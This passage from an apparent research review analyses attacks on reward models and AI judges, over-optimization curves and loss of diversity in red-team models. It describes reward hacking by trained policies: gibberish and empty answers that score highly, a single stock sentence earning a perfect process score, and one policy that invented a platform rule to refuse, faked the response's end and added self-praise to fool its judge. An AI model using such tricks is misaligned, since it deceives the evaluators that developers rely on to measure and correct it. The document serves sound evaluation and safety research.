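Several things could explain the 24 percent success rate. Llama 405B may have overlooked the gibberish or thought that the rest of the answer made up for it. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may fool AI judges as well as reward models, in which case an AI judge would underestimate the attack. That seems especially plausible here because the target, as its name shows, is also from the Llama 3.1 family. The rule about order also matters, because if the judge favored whichever response came first, the attack would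 not count as a success. Llama 405B therefore did not necessarily prefer the gibberish in the other 76 percent of cases.

The practical conclusion depends on the judge. A developer relying on Llama 405B alone would have ranked the 70-billion-parameter model as by far the most robust of the three, but the human annotators found it about as easy to fool as the 340-billion-parameter one. The human judgments deserve more weight, because a reward model is supposed to predict human preference and people can hardly miss the flaws in text like this. They would deserve less weight if the exploits were subtle errors like those the sneaky prover learned to write.

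AI judges can also err in the other direction, by overcounting successes. DeepSeek-R1 rated 56 percent of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model as successful, while humans rated 20 percent as successful. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have counted as successes at least 45 percent of the attacks that humans judged to have failed. Some of this gap may come from different standards, since the humans could call two responses equal and might not have minded a few clumsy synonyms.

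An AI judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still be unfit to serve as the gold reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested AI judges that compare an answer to a math problem with a reference answer. One small judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was 97.9 percent accurate on a fixed test but accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63 percent of 471 problems. Another, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each of the 14 strings they tried on at most 0.4 percent of problems. Submitting a few such strings is an easy way to check an AI judge before using it as the gold reward.

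### What the adversaries found, and where else it worked

The three reward models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long responses despite nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model could give them to responses without punctuation. Repeating the prompt is worse than omitting punctuation, because a repeated prompt is useless to the person who asked, while an unpunctuated answer may still contain the right information.

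Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether attacks made for one reward model worked on others. They report weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

Part of this result follows from the method. The adversaries that attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron used the 70-billion-parameter model as their quality signal. They earned reward for responses that it scored low, so those responses could hardly have fooled it too. The lack of transfer in the opposite direction is better evidence. The adversary against the 70-billion-parameter model used an unnamed in-house model as its signal, and its exploits didn't transfer to the larger Nemotron even though nothing in its reward discouraged exploits that would fool both models.

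If faults are this specific to each reward model, a list of exploits from one model is a poor test of the next, and evaluators have to attack each new model directly.

### Reward models released in 2025

Zhang and colleagues did this for two reward models from Skywork's second series, released in 2025. Besides the scrambled vocabulary described earlier, they tried a simpler way to produce gibberish. Language models represent each token as a number, and different model families number their tokens differently. For the Llama-based target, the policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote ordinary text, and the researchers decoded its token numbers with Llama's vocabulary. For the Qwen-based target, they used a Llama-family policy and Qwen's vocabulary. They counted an attack as successful if the response outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

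| Target | Scrambled vocabulary | Another model's vocabulary | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 97.9% | 1.0% |

No human or AI judge checked the responses. This matters less than usual because the published examples are strings of code identifiers and fragments of several languages that don't answer the prompts. The attack's success clearly came from the training, since the success rate before training was 1.1 percent with the scrambled vocabulary and the Llama-based target.

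Each figure comes from 800 responses, eight for each of 100 prompts, but the results aren't independent. With the scrambled vocabulary, 743 responses beat GPT-5's answer on the Qwen-based target. If every attempt had an independent 92.9 percent chance of success, eight attempts on the same prompt would almost never all fail. But all eight failed on six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. More attempts from the same adversary would therefore have helped very little.

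Some of the exploits also failed when the responses were shortened. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the version with another model's vocabulary to 1,792 tokens, the Llama-based target's average score was about 7, well below its average for GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average was above 30. A 1,792-token cap would have protected a developer from these outputs, but an adversary trained under that cap might have found other exploits.

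Editing attacks can work on the same series of models if they try enough variants. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three bad ones that the models had ranked correctly. They edited each bad response until it outscored the good one. Their search tried 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps, or at most 131,072 in total.

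Simple edits to characters and words succeeded 84 percent of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and replacements that a language model had proposed as plausible in context succeeded 94 percent of the time. Size alone evidently didn't make the models robust, since the 3-billion-parameter version resisted best, with attack success rates of 57 and 90 percent, and the 1-billion-parameter version did about as badly as the largest.

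TextFooler's poor results in the earlier tables therefore don't show that word swaps can't fool a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues allowed it at most 100 variants per prompt. They also started from ordinary responses, so the swaps had to make the text worse. Tamber and colleagues started from responses that were already bad, so the swaps only had to raise the score.

Their tests on retrievers, which score passages for a search engine, show that a small search for attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. A search with 8 × 8 variants per step and 128 steps succeeded 72 percent of the time on an ordinary retriever and 9 percent of the time on one they had trained to resist such edits. With 16 times as many variants in total, the rates rose to 99.7 and 78 percent.

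Reward models fail much less often on a fixed collection of bad responses than against any of these searches. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit a known weakness. On average, each model failed to prefer the good response in 15.9 to 32.5 percent of pairs, counting ties as failures. Failure rates were much higher for some weaknesses. One 3-billion-parameter model failed on 79 percent of pairs in which the bad response had its expressions of uncertainty removed.

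### What an exploit costs

Training one Adv-RM adversary takes about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or 192 GPU-hours. Ordinary training takes 224 GPU-hours, with 32 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 192 for the policy trained against it. Finding an exploit therefore takes about as much compute as training the policy that might learn it.

Bukharin and colleagues put the total at 672 GPU-hours for attacking and retraining the reward model twice and then training the final policy, three times what ordinary training takes. This covers one initial reward model (32), two adversaries (384), two retrained reward models (64) and the final policy (192). It appears to leave out the second reward model, which would add 32 GPU-hours if it had to be trained. The total would also be higher for a target with 340 billion parameters, since the adversary needs a score from it for every response.

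Each round takes 192 GPU-hours and contributes around 1,000 adversarial pairs to the new training data, which is less than 12 minutes of GPU time per pair. If all 1,000 pairs show the same fault, however, the full 192 GPU-hours went into finding a single exploit.

An alternative to training an adversary is to sample many responses from the starting policy and keep any that the target scores highly but the quality signal marks as bad. If each response has an independent probability p of being an exploit, the chance of finding at least one in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1 percent chance per attempt, which gives about a 60 percent chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. Finding an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses takes 10,000 samples for a 63 percent chance and about 30,000 for 95 percent. Each new prompt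 requires the same number of samples again, whereas a trained adversary can apply what it has learned to every new prompt.

For a rough comparison, suppose one GPU can write and score ten responses per second. Sampling 10,000 responses for one prompt then takes 17 minutes, so the 192 GPU-hours used for training would cover about 690 prompts. Training uses less GPU time than sampling only above that number. For an exploit that occurs once in a million responses, training uses less GPU time with as few as seven prompts.

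This comparison assumes that the adversary can learn the exploit, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and found that only 19, or about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 known tricks for fooling AI judges. When they trained policies with a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the only reward, a trick began to take over only after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

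The researchers' runs lasted 300 training steps, with 256 responses per step. At the natural rate, collecting even 234 rewards would take about 8,400 steps, assuming the rate stayed constant and the judge accepted every response that used a trick. In one run with an unmodified policy, only 5 of 76,800 responses used a trick, and exploitation did not take hold. To study exploitation at all, the researchers had to plant the tricks in the data they used to fine-tune the starting policy.

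For an isolated exploit this rare, sampling would be better than training unless there were a great many prompts to attack. Training has the advantage when partial progress toward an exploit earns more reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so the policy of Zhang and colleagues could start from strongly negative scores and improve gradually as its gibberish got slightly better. A judge that only returns yes or no doesn't reward partial progress. Adv-RM's reward is also graded, which may be why it found exploits that ordinary sampling would rarely have found.

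A search that edits each response separately needs no training beforehand, but the edits to one response don't help with the next. The gradient-guided version by Tamber and colleagues took about 24 hours on one H100 processor to attack a 3-billion-parameter reward model, or about five minutes for each of the 300 bad responses.

### Comparing attackers fairly

The published success rates come from attacks that differ in almost every respect that could affect them.

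| Attack | Training beforehand | Information used | Tries per prompt | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Yes | Scores from the target and a second reward model | 4 | The gold reward prefers the ordinary response |
| TextFooler, as run by Bukharin and colleagues | No | The target's scores | 50 to 100 | Same as for Adv-RM |
| Edits by Tamber and colleagues | No | The target's scores, plus gradients in one version | Up to 131,072 for each bad response | The bad response outscores the good one |
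| Gibberish by Zhang and colleagues | Yes | The target's scores | 1 | The response outscores GPT-5's |

Even Bukharin and colleagues didn't compare the attacks under equal conditions in their experiments. TextFooler had many more tries than Adv-RM, but it kept the variant that most raised the target's score. Adv-RM kept the response with the highest R₁ − λR₂, so it could use the second reward model to discard attempts that weren't bad enough. A fair test would give both attacks the same information for choosing among their attempts.

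Research on jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, shows that success rates can mislead when methods get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89 percent and another had 31 percent. The first method used the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second used only one. With 392 tries per request, a method that works 1 percent of the time per response succeeds on 98 percent of requests. The researchers also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got at least one harmful reply to 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on that model, although with a different judge.

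Methods given the same number of tries can still use different amounts of compute, because some write far longer texts or run additional models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) therefore plots each method's success rate against the average number of tokens it uses, and some methods that use few tokens come close to methods that use many more. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives less credit to a success the more steps it took. Neither measure suits a trained adversary, because neither counts the compute used in training. Adv-RM would appear to need almost no compute, since it makes only four short attempts per prompt after 192 GPU-hours of training.

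A comparison of attacks on reward models should hold the target, prompts, definition of success and gold reward constant. Every attacker should get the same total number of queries to the target and the same total compute, with training counted in both. Researchers could also report the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the target. Attackers should also have the same access to the target, because gradients help a great deal. Tamber and colleagues used gradients in one version of their search, and Tiwari and colleagues used them in some attacks on process reward models. The comparison should also include the number of prompts, because training an attacker is worthwhile only if it is used on many of them.

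Bukharin and colleagues left out the most informative baseline, which is to sample from the starting policy and keep the response with the highest R₁ − λR₂. This would probably fail with a few dozen samples, because disagreement between reward models was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses, but with 10,000 it might also find repeated prompts and misplaced gibberish. The comparison would show how much of Adv-RM's lead comes from training the adversary.

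## Does ordinary training against a reward model find the same faults?

Training a policy on a reward model's scores already involves searching for high-scoring responses, so this search takes no extra computation. In the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, it rarely exposed the same faults as an adversary, and the over-optimized policy passed the strict test in only 1.34 percent of attempts. There would be little reason to spend another 192 GPU-hours on an adversary if ordinary training found the same faults. In other experiments, though, ordinary training has produced a policy that answers every question with the same empty sentence.

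### The over-optimization curve

Researchers had often noticed that too much training against a reward model makes a policy worse, but they had seldom measured the effect because doing so takes a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. Finally, they trained policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

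The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

R is the average gain in gold reward since the start of training, log is the natural logarithm, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting policy. The constant a governs the early gains, and b governs how quickly they run out. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

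| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Past a distance of 7.4, the policy is worse than it was before training, although the reward model rates it higher than ever.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. In the example, cutting b to 0.4 moves the peak out to a distance of 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, and the larger one gained less because it started better. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

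The curve describes averages, so it can't show a developer which faults a policy has found. A small drop in gold reward could mean that every answer has some padding or that a few answers are gibberish. The distance d is not a reliable guide either. If a policy learns to give only one response, which its starting policy gave with probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p). In the toy example from the beginning of the report, the starting policy repeated the prompt 0.1 percent of the time, so a policy that did nothing else would have a KL divergence of 6.9, which is almost exactly where the curve above peaks.

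Gao and colleagues similarly noted that a small, well-aimed change can transform a policy's behavior with little KL divergence. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curve might stop holding once policies could do so.

### What later work has added

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model to exploit. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, and the fit had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

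Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simplified model in which response qualities follow a bell curve. A policy's gain is limited both by its KL budget and by how much information the comparisons provide about which responses are good. The formula also suggests that the budget, K, should grow at the same rate as log M, since a larger budget only adds room for over-optimization.

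The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons, √log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, although log M did about equally well for the smallest reward model. Using 500 times as much data raises √log M by about 40 percent, from 2.5 to 3.6. More data of the same kind therefore seems a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimize against.

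But Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from an unchanged policy, then picked the highest-scoring ones or reweighted them all. An exploit that this policy writes once in a million responses would turn up about once in the whole experiment. Reinforcement learning can gradually make such an exploit more likely, so the formula is better evidence about ordinary errors in a reward model than about rare ones.

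### Three levels of pressure

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues compared methods more directly by using each to attack the same three process reward models for mathematics: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. All three score each step of a solution between 0 and 1. The researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution with the Skywork models, because those models estimate the chance of success. They used the lowest step score with the Qwen model, which is meant to find the first error.

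The mildest attack, making fixed edits to existing solutions, requires no access to the reward model. When GPT-4o reworded, lengthened, shortened or reordered solutions, the average scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models changed by no more than 0.04. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in a question, but not in its solution, lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 on average and the Skywork model's by 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered their scores by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

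The results for pairing a solution with an unrelated question are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably penalized the mismatch and the Qwen model largely missed it, but the average drop they report is slightly larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

The next attack used gradients, so it needed the reward model's weights. The researchers took eight wrong solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. They searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score the most when added to all eight solutions. They then added the same tokens to eight wrong solutions to 2025 AIME problems.

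The last attack was ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores. It trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt, as RLOO does.

| Measurement | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 2024 solutions, unaltered | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
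| Same solutions with 100 optimized tokens | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| Wrong 2025 solutions, unaltered | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| Same solutions with those 100 tokens | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| Reward reached by reinforcement learning | above 0.8 | not tested | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of the trained policy | 3–4% at best | not tested | 0% |

The small Skywork model failed both tests. The gradient search barely changed the larger one's scores, which could mean that size helps, but eight solutions are too few to settle it.

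On the Qwen model, the eight solutions averaged 0.658 with nothing added, while the gradient search's best average with 100 optimized tokens was 0.437. Because the search did worse than adding nothing, its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust. Reinforcement learning showed that it wasn't. Within 100 steps, the policy reached a perfect score by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

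The two attacks probably had such different results because the gradient search had to leave the wrong solution in place. When the lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole solution, one step that the model scores as wrong keeps that score low, whatever surrounds it. The policy could leave out every step, including the wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues credit the lowest-step rule for the model's resistance to the gradient search, but the same rule let a solution with no mathematics in it score 1.0.

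### Was the gain in score only style?

The policy trained against Skywork-1.5B wrote elaborate solutions rather than falling back on one sentence, but they were nearly always wrong. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know whether its reasoning had improved without reaching correct answers, or whether it had only learned a style that the reward model scored highly. They had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the reward came from the reasoning, rewording should not lower the score.

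The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rewording, the trained policy's average fell by 0.169 to 0.472. The researchers therefore attribute 43 percent of the gain (0.169/0.395) to style.

That figure needs a control in which the untrained policy's solutions are also reworded. If rewording lowered their scores by 0.05, the share due to learned style would be 30 percent. The earlier edits suggest a smaller effect, since rewording lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, but those edits were to ordinary solutions scored by the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. If the control also showed a small drop, it would mean that a reward model can be insensitive to wording in ordinary solutions and quite sensitive to it in solutions that a policy has optimized.

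The other 57 percent survived a change of wording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because a habit of writing more steps or using more impressive methods than the problem requires would also survive. There is little sign of improved mathematics, since accuracy is only 3 to 4 percent, or about one correct answer out of the competition's 30 problems a year.

The abstract misleadingly reports rewards above 0.9, accuracy below 4 percent and a 43 percent share for style as if they described the same policies. Only the run against the Qwen model exceeded a reward of 0.9. The 43 percent figure comes from the Skywork run alone, for which the paper reports a training reward above 0.8.

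A bigger limitation is the choice of policy and problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly ever solve an AIME problem, so it had almost no way to earn reward with correct solutions. When all of its attempts at a problem are wrong, GRPO compares only wrong solutions and reinforces whichever scores highest. The difficulty of the problems then serves the same purpose as an adversary's quality signal, because nearly everything the policy can write is bad. The experiment shows convincingly that these reward models have serious faults, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy able to solve half the problems would learn to exploit them.

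### Policies trained against AI judges

Training against an AI judge can also have quite mild effects. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write instructions for a second, fixed model that answered the user's question. The reward was the score that an AI judge, Command R+, gave the answer. The table shows average scores, from 1 to 10, on MT-Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions.

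| Model answering | Without the instructions | With the instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

Alazraki and colleagues report that the instructions also work with answering models and judges not used in training, and that human evaluators rarely flag the resulting answers. They present the method as an attack on AI judges. But the scores in the table come from the judge used in training, and good instructions can also improve the answers, so a higher score doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake. If this is an exploit, it is the kind that leaves a usable answer.

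In another study, whether training found the judge's faults depended on the random seed. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, using ten random seeds. In five of the ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. On easier, grade-school problems, this happened in three of ten runs. Across both sets, 88 percent of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty.

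The judge had the same fault in all ten runs, but a developer who had done only one run could easily have missed it. If exploitation develops in three runs out of ten, a developer needs nine runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

A more capable policy exploited the same judge less. The judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, compared with an average of 655 for the small policy. A few runs with very high counts raised that average considerably, and three runs is a small sample. Still, 85 percent of the answers the judge accepted from the larger policy were correct, compared with 53 percent for the small one, as one would expect if a policy exploits the judge partly because it lacks a better way to earn reward.

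Li and colleagues had also searched directly for short strings that a judge would accept in place of an answer. Their results for two specialized judges show that this search and training can find very different faults. On Omni-Judge, at least one string from their pool worked on more than 96 percent of the problems in three of the four test sets, but the small policy never discovered this weakness in training. A judge called general-verifier accepted the strings on fewer than 4 percent of the problems in every set, yet all five training runs against it ended in exploitation. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made one up and approved it. The search was unlikely to reveal this because it tested only short strings in place of answers.

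### Exploits that fool the gold reward too

In all these cases, a trustworthy measure of quality would have revealed the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe policies that fooled this measure too. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold reward, and they used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests.

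Every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately repeated the pattern from 2022. The training judge's scores approached 9 while the gold reward rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the gold reward's peak and delayed its fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the gold reward kept rising to the end of training, but when Liu and colleagues read the responses of the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that it had learned to trick the gold judge. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then inserted text suggesting that the response had ended and added an assessment praising the refusal. All 100 responses that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against such tricks, and several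 further changes to the instructions didn't help.

The exploit also worked with a different judge and a different way of scoring. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's creative-writing requests, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 percent on its hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 and 86.2 percent, close to o3 on both. This second policy had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own response met, so GPT-4.1 marked the competing response down for ignoring them.

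The training judges probably inherited the weakness from the gold judge. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the gold reward fell during policy training, as it had with the judges that scored immediately. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses, which went from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately had agreed slightly better than either, at 87.8. So agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict which kind of failure each judge would lead to.

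This was still ordinary training, with no quality signal. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, presumably when the policies found their strategies. A developer who had stopped at step 600 would probably have seen nothing wrong. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 32 A100 processors, or 3,840 GPU-hours, not counting the machines that ran the judge. That is 20 times the compute used to train an Adv-RM adversary. The result also depended on the policy, and those built on Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2.

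### When ordinary training exposes a fault

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, starting probability times e^(R/β), helps to explain why the results vary so much. Suppose the starting policy writes good answers with probability p and a certain exploit with probability q. The exploit becomes more common than the good answers only if

R(exploit) − R(good) > β log(p/q)

With β at 0.1, a policy that answers well half the time and writes the exploit once in 2,000 responses will end up writing the exploit more often than good answers if the exploit scores at least 0.69 higher. If the policy answers well only once in 1,000 responses, a lead of 0.07 is enough at the same exploit rate. The exploit must also beat ordinary wrong answers, which is easier because a decent reward model scores them low. The small model on AIME problems is roughly like this second policy.

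Without a penalty, any reward advantage is enough to reinforce an exploit, as long as the policy writes that exploit during training. Most policies can easily produce an empty answer or a stock opening sentence. A fake refusal with a made-up rule takes much longer to develop, and some policies may never write the strings that fool Omni-Judge.

If the exploit scores lower than a good answer, the left side of the inequality is negative and ordinary training will not favor the exploit at any setting of β, unless good answers are even rarer. This is probably the main reason over-optimization was a much weaker attack than Adv-RM. Adv-RM's exploits only had to outscore the starting policy's average response, while ordinary training pushes the policy toward the highest score it can get. On everyday requests, a capable policy can get high scores by writing good answers and adding other features that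 raise the score, such as extra length or a particular format. Ordinary training therefore misses the worst faults, because exploiting them never gives the best score.

An adversary can find those hidden faults before harder prompts or a weaker penalty expose them, but it could easily have missed the fake refusals. If Liu and colleagues had trained an Adv-RM adversary against their reasoning judge, with gpt-oss-120b as the quality signal, the adversary would have received a very low reward for the refusals because both judges rated them highly. Ordinary training found that exploit, and the researchers recognized it only by reading the responses.

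## Why does an adversary settle on one exploit, and what widens its search?

The policy that learned to exploit the Qwen process reward model eventually answered every problem with the same sentence. Adversaries often narrow in a similar way, which researchers call collapse: by the end of training, nearly everything they write is one exploit or a minor variant of it. Even if the target has a dozen faults, a collapsed adversary will demonstrate only one, however many responses its developers collect.

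### Two causes of collapse

An adversary settles on one exploit partly because training exaggerates small differences in reward. Under the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β). Suppose two exploits are equally likely at first and have rewards of 3.0 and 2.5. At the optimum, the odds in favor of the first are e^(0.5/β), which is 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.5 and 148 to 1 when β is 0.1. At 148 to 1, someone who reads 100 of the adversary's responses has only an even chance of seeing the second exploit.

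Juneja and colleagues use the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. They prove that the best policy under the penalty gives a nonzero probability to every output the starting policy could produce. The proof is correct but offers little practical protection, because a nonzero probability can be one in 149 or one in a billion.

Adv-RM's reward probably makes the adversary more likely to settle on one exploit, because it multiplies the second reward model's score by about 10. If that model scores one exploit 0.3 points lower than another, their rewards differ by 3 points. With a KL penalty at a β of 0.5, the optimal policy would favor one exploit over the other by e⁶, or about 400 to 1.

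The other cause is that reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit that the adversary never writes. An exploit that makes up one response in 1,000 has a 23 percent chance of appearing in a batch of 256 responses. A more common exploit becomes more frequent with every batch. Once it makes up 90 percent of responses and everything else has shrunk in proportion, the rare exploit is down to one response in 10,000 and has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing in a batch. An adversary can therefore lose an exploit that would have earned more reward than the one it settles on.

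A remedy for one of these causes may not fix the other. A higher β evens out the odds between exploits the adversary already writes but doesn't help it find new ones. Wider exploration may find a new exploit, but training can then suppress it because it scores half a point less than the established one.

### Collapse in red-team models

Researchers have measured diversity mainly in red-team models. During training, a red-team model repeatedly writes a prompt, a chatbot replies, and a classifier scores the reply. The score becomes the red-team model's reward.

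In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for where in this loop the narrowing begins. The red-team model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A small chatbot, Phi-4-mini, answered them, and a classifier decided whether each attack had succeeded. The red-team model was rewarded only for success. Tava measured diversity with sentence embeddings, which represent texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The table gives the average distance between attacks for the same request, as a share of the distance before training. It also gives the attacks' success rate against the original chatbot, which was 4 percent before training.

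| Training condition | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Success after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chatbot | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Chatbot also retrained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Chatbot also retrained, red-team model learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The fixed chatbot is the closest match to a fixed reward model, and the red-team model that faced it lost half its diversity within 12 updates. So collapse doesn't require an opponent that keeps closing off old attacks. It's less clear that a fixed opponent speeds up collapse, because Tava did only one run per condition, and the first two conditions differed in diversity by 0.16 after two updates even though their setups were the same until then.

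The records fit the idea that training exaggerates small advantages. By the end of the fixed-chatbot run, between 80 and 92 percent of attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the others. The red-team model had mostly stopped using attacks that worked nearly half the time in order to gain 13 percentage points. As a rough guide, with the run's low KL weight of 0.005, the formula turns an advantage of 0.13 into odds of e²⁶, or about 200 billion to one, though training stopped long before it reached that optimum.

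From the first update, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so rewarding success favored a narrower set. However, Tava didn't measure whether a rewarded attack became more likely afterwards. In three earlier runs, how overrepresented a strategy was among successes hardly predicted how much its share grew in the next round, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. Exaggerated advantages are therefore a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test.

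Those three runs are from Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). They kept 61 to 63 percent of their original diversity, while the success rate of the first attack on each request rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues had already reported a similar loss of diversity in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), where they trained a red-team model and a chatbot against each other. They tried two recent techniques against entropy collapse, in which a policy's choice of words becomes nearly deterministic. Neither solved the problem, possibly because a model can vary its words a great deal without changing its strategy.

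Perez and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first work of this kind. With a weak KL penalty, more than 40 percent of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as successful as those of paid human testers. Adding some of the successful questions to the untrained model's prompt as examples also raised the success rate while keeping the questions about as varied.

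### Collapse onto the classifier's mistakes

A red-team model can also settle on prompts whose replies the classifier wrongly flags as harmful. Suppose the classifier scores harmful replies at 0.90 but gives one kind of harmless reply 0.99. If both kinds are equally common at first and β is 0.02, the optimal red-team model elicits the harmless kind 90 times as often as the harmful kind. The reported success rate would then be close to 100 percent, although almost all the replies were harmless.

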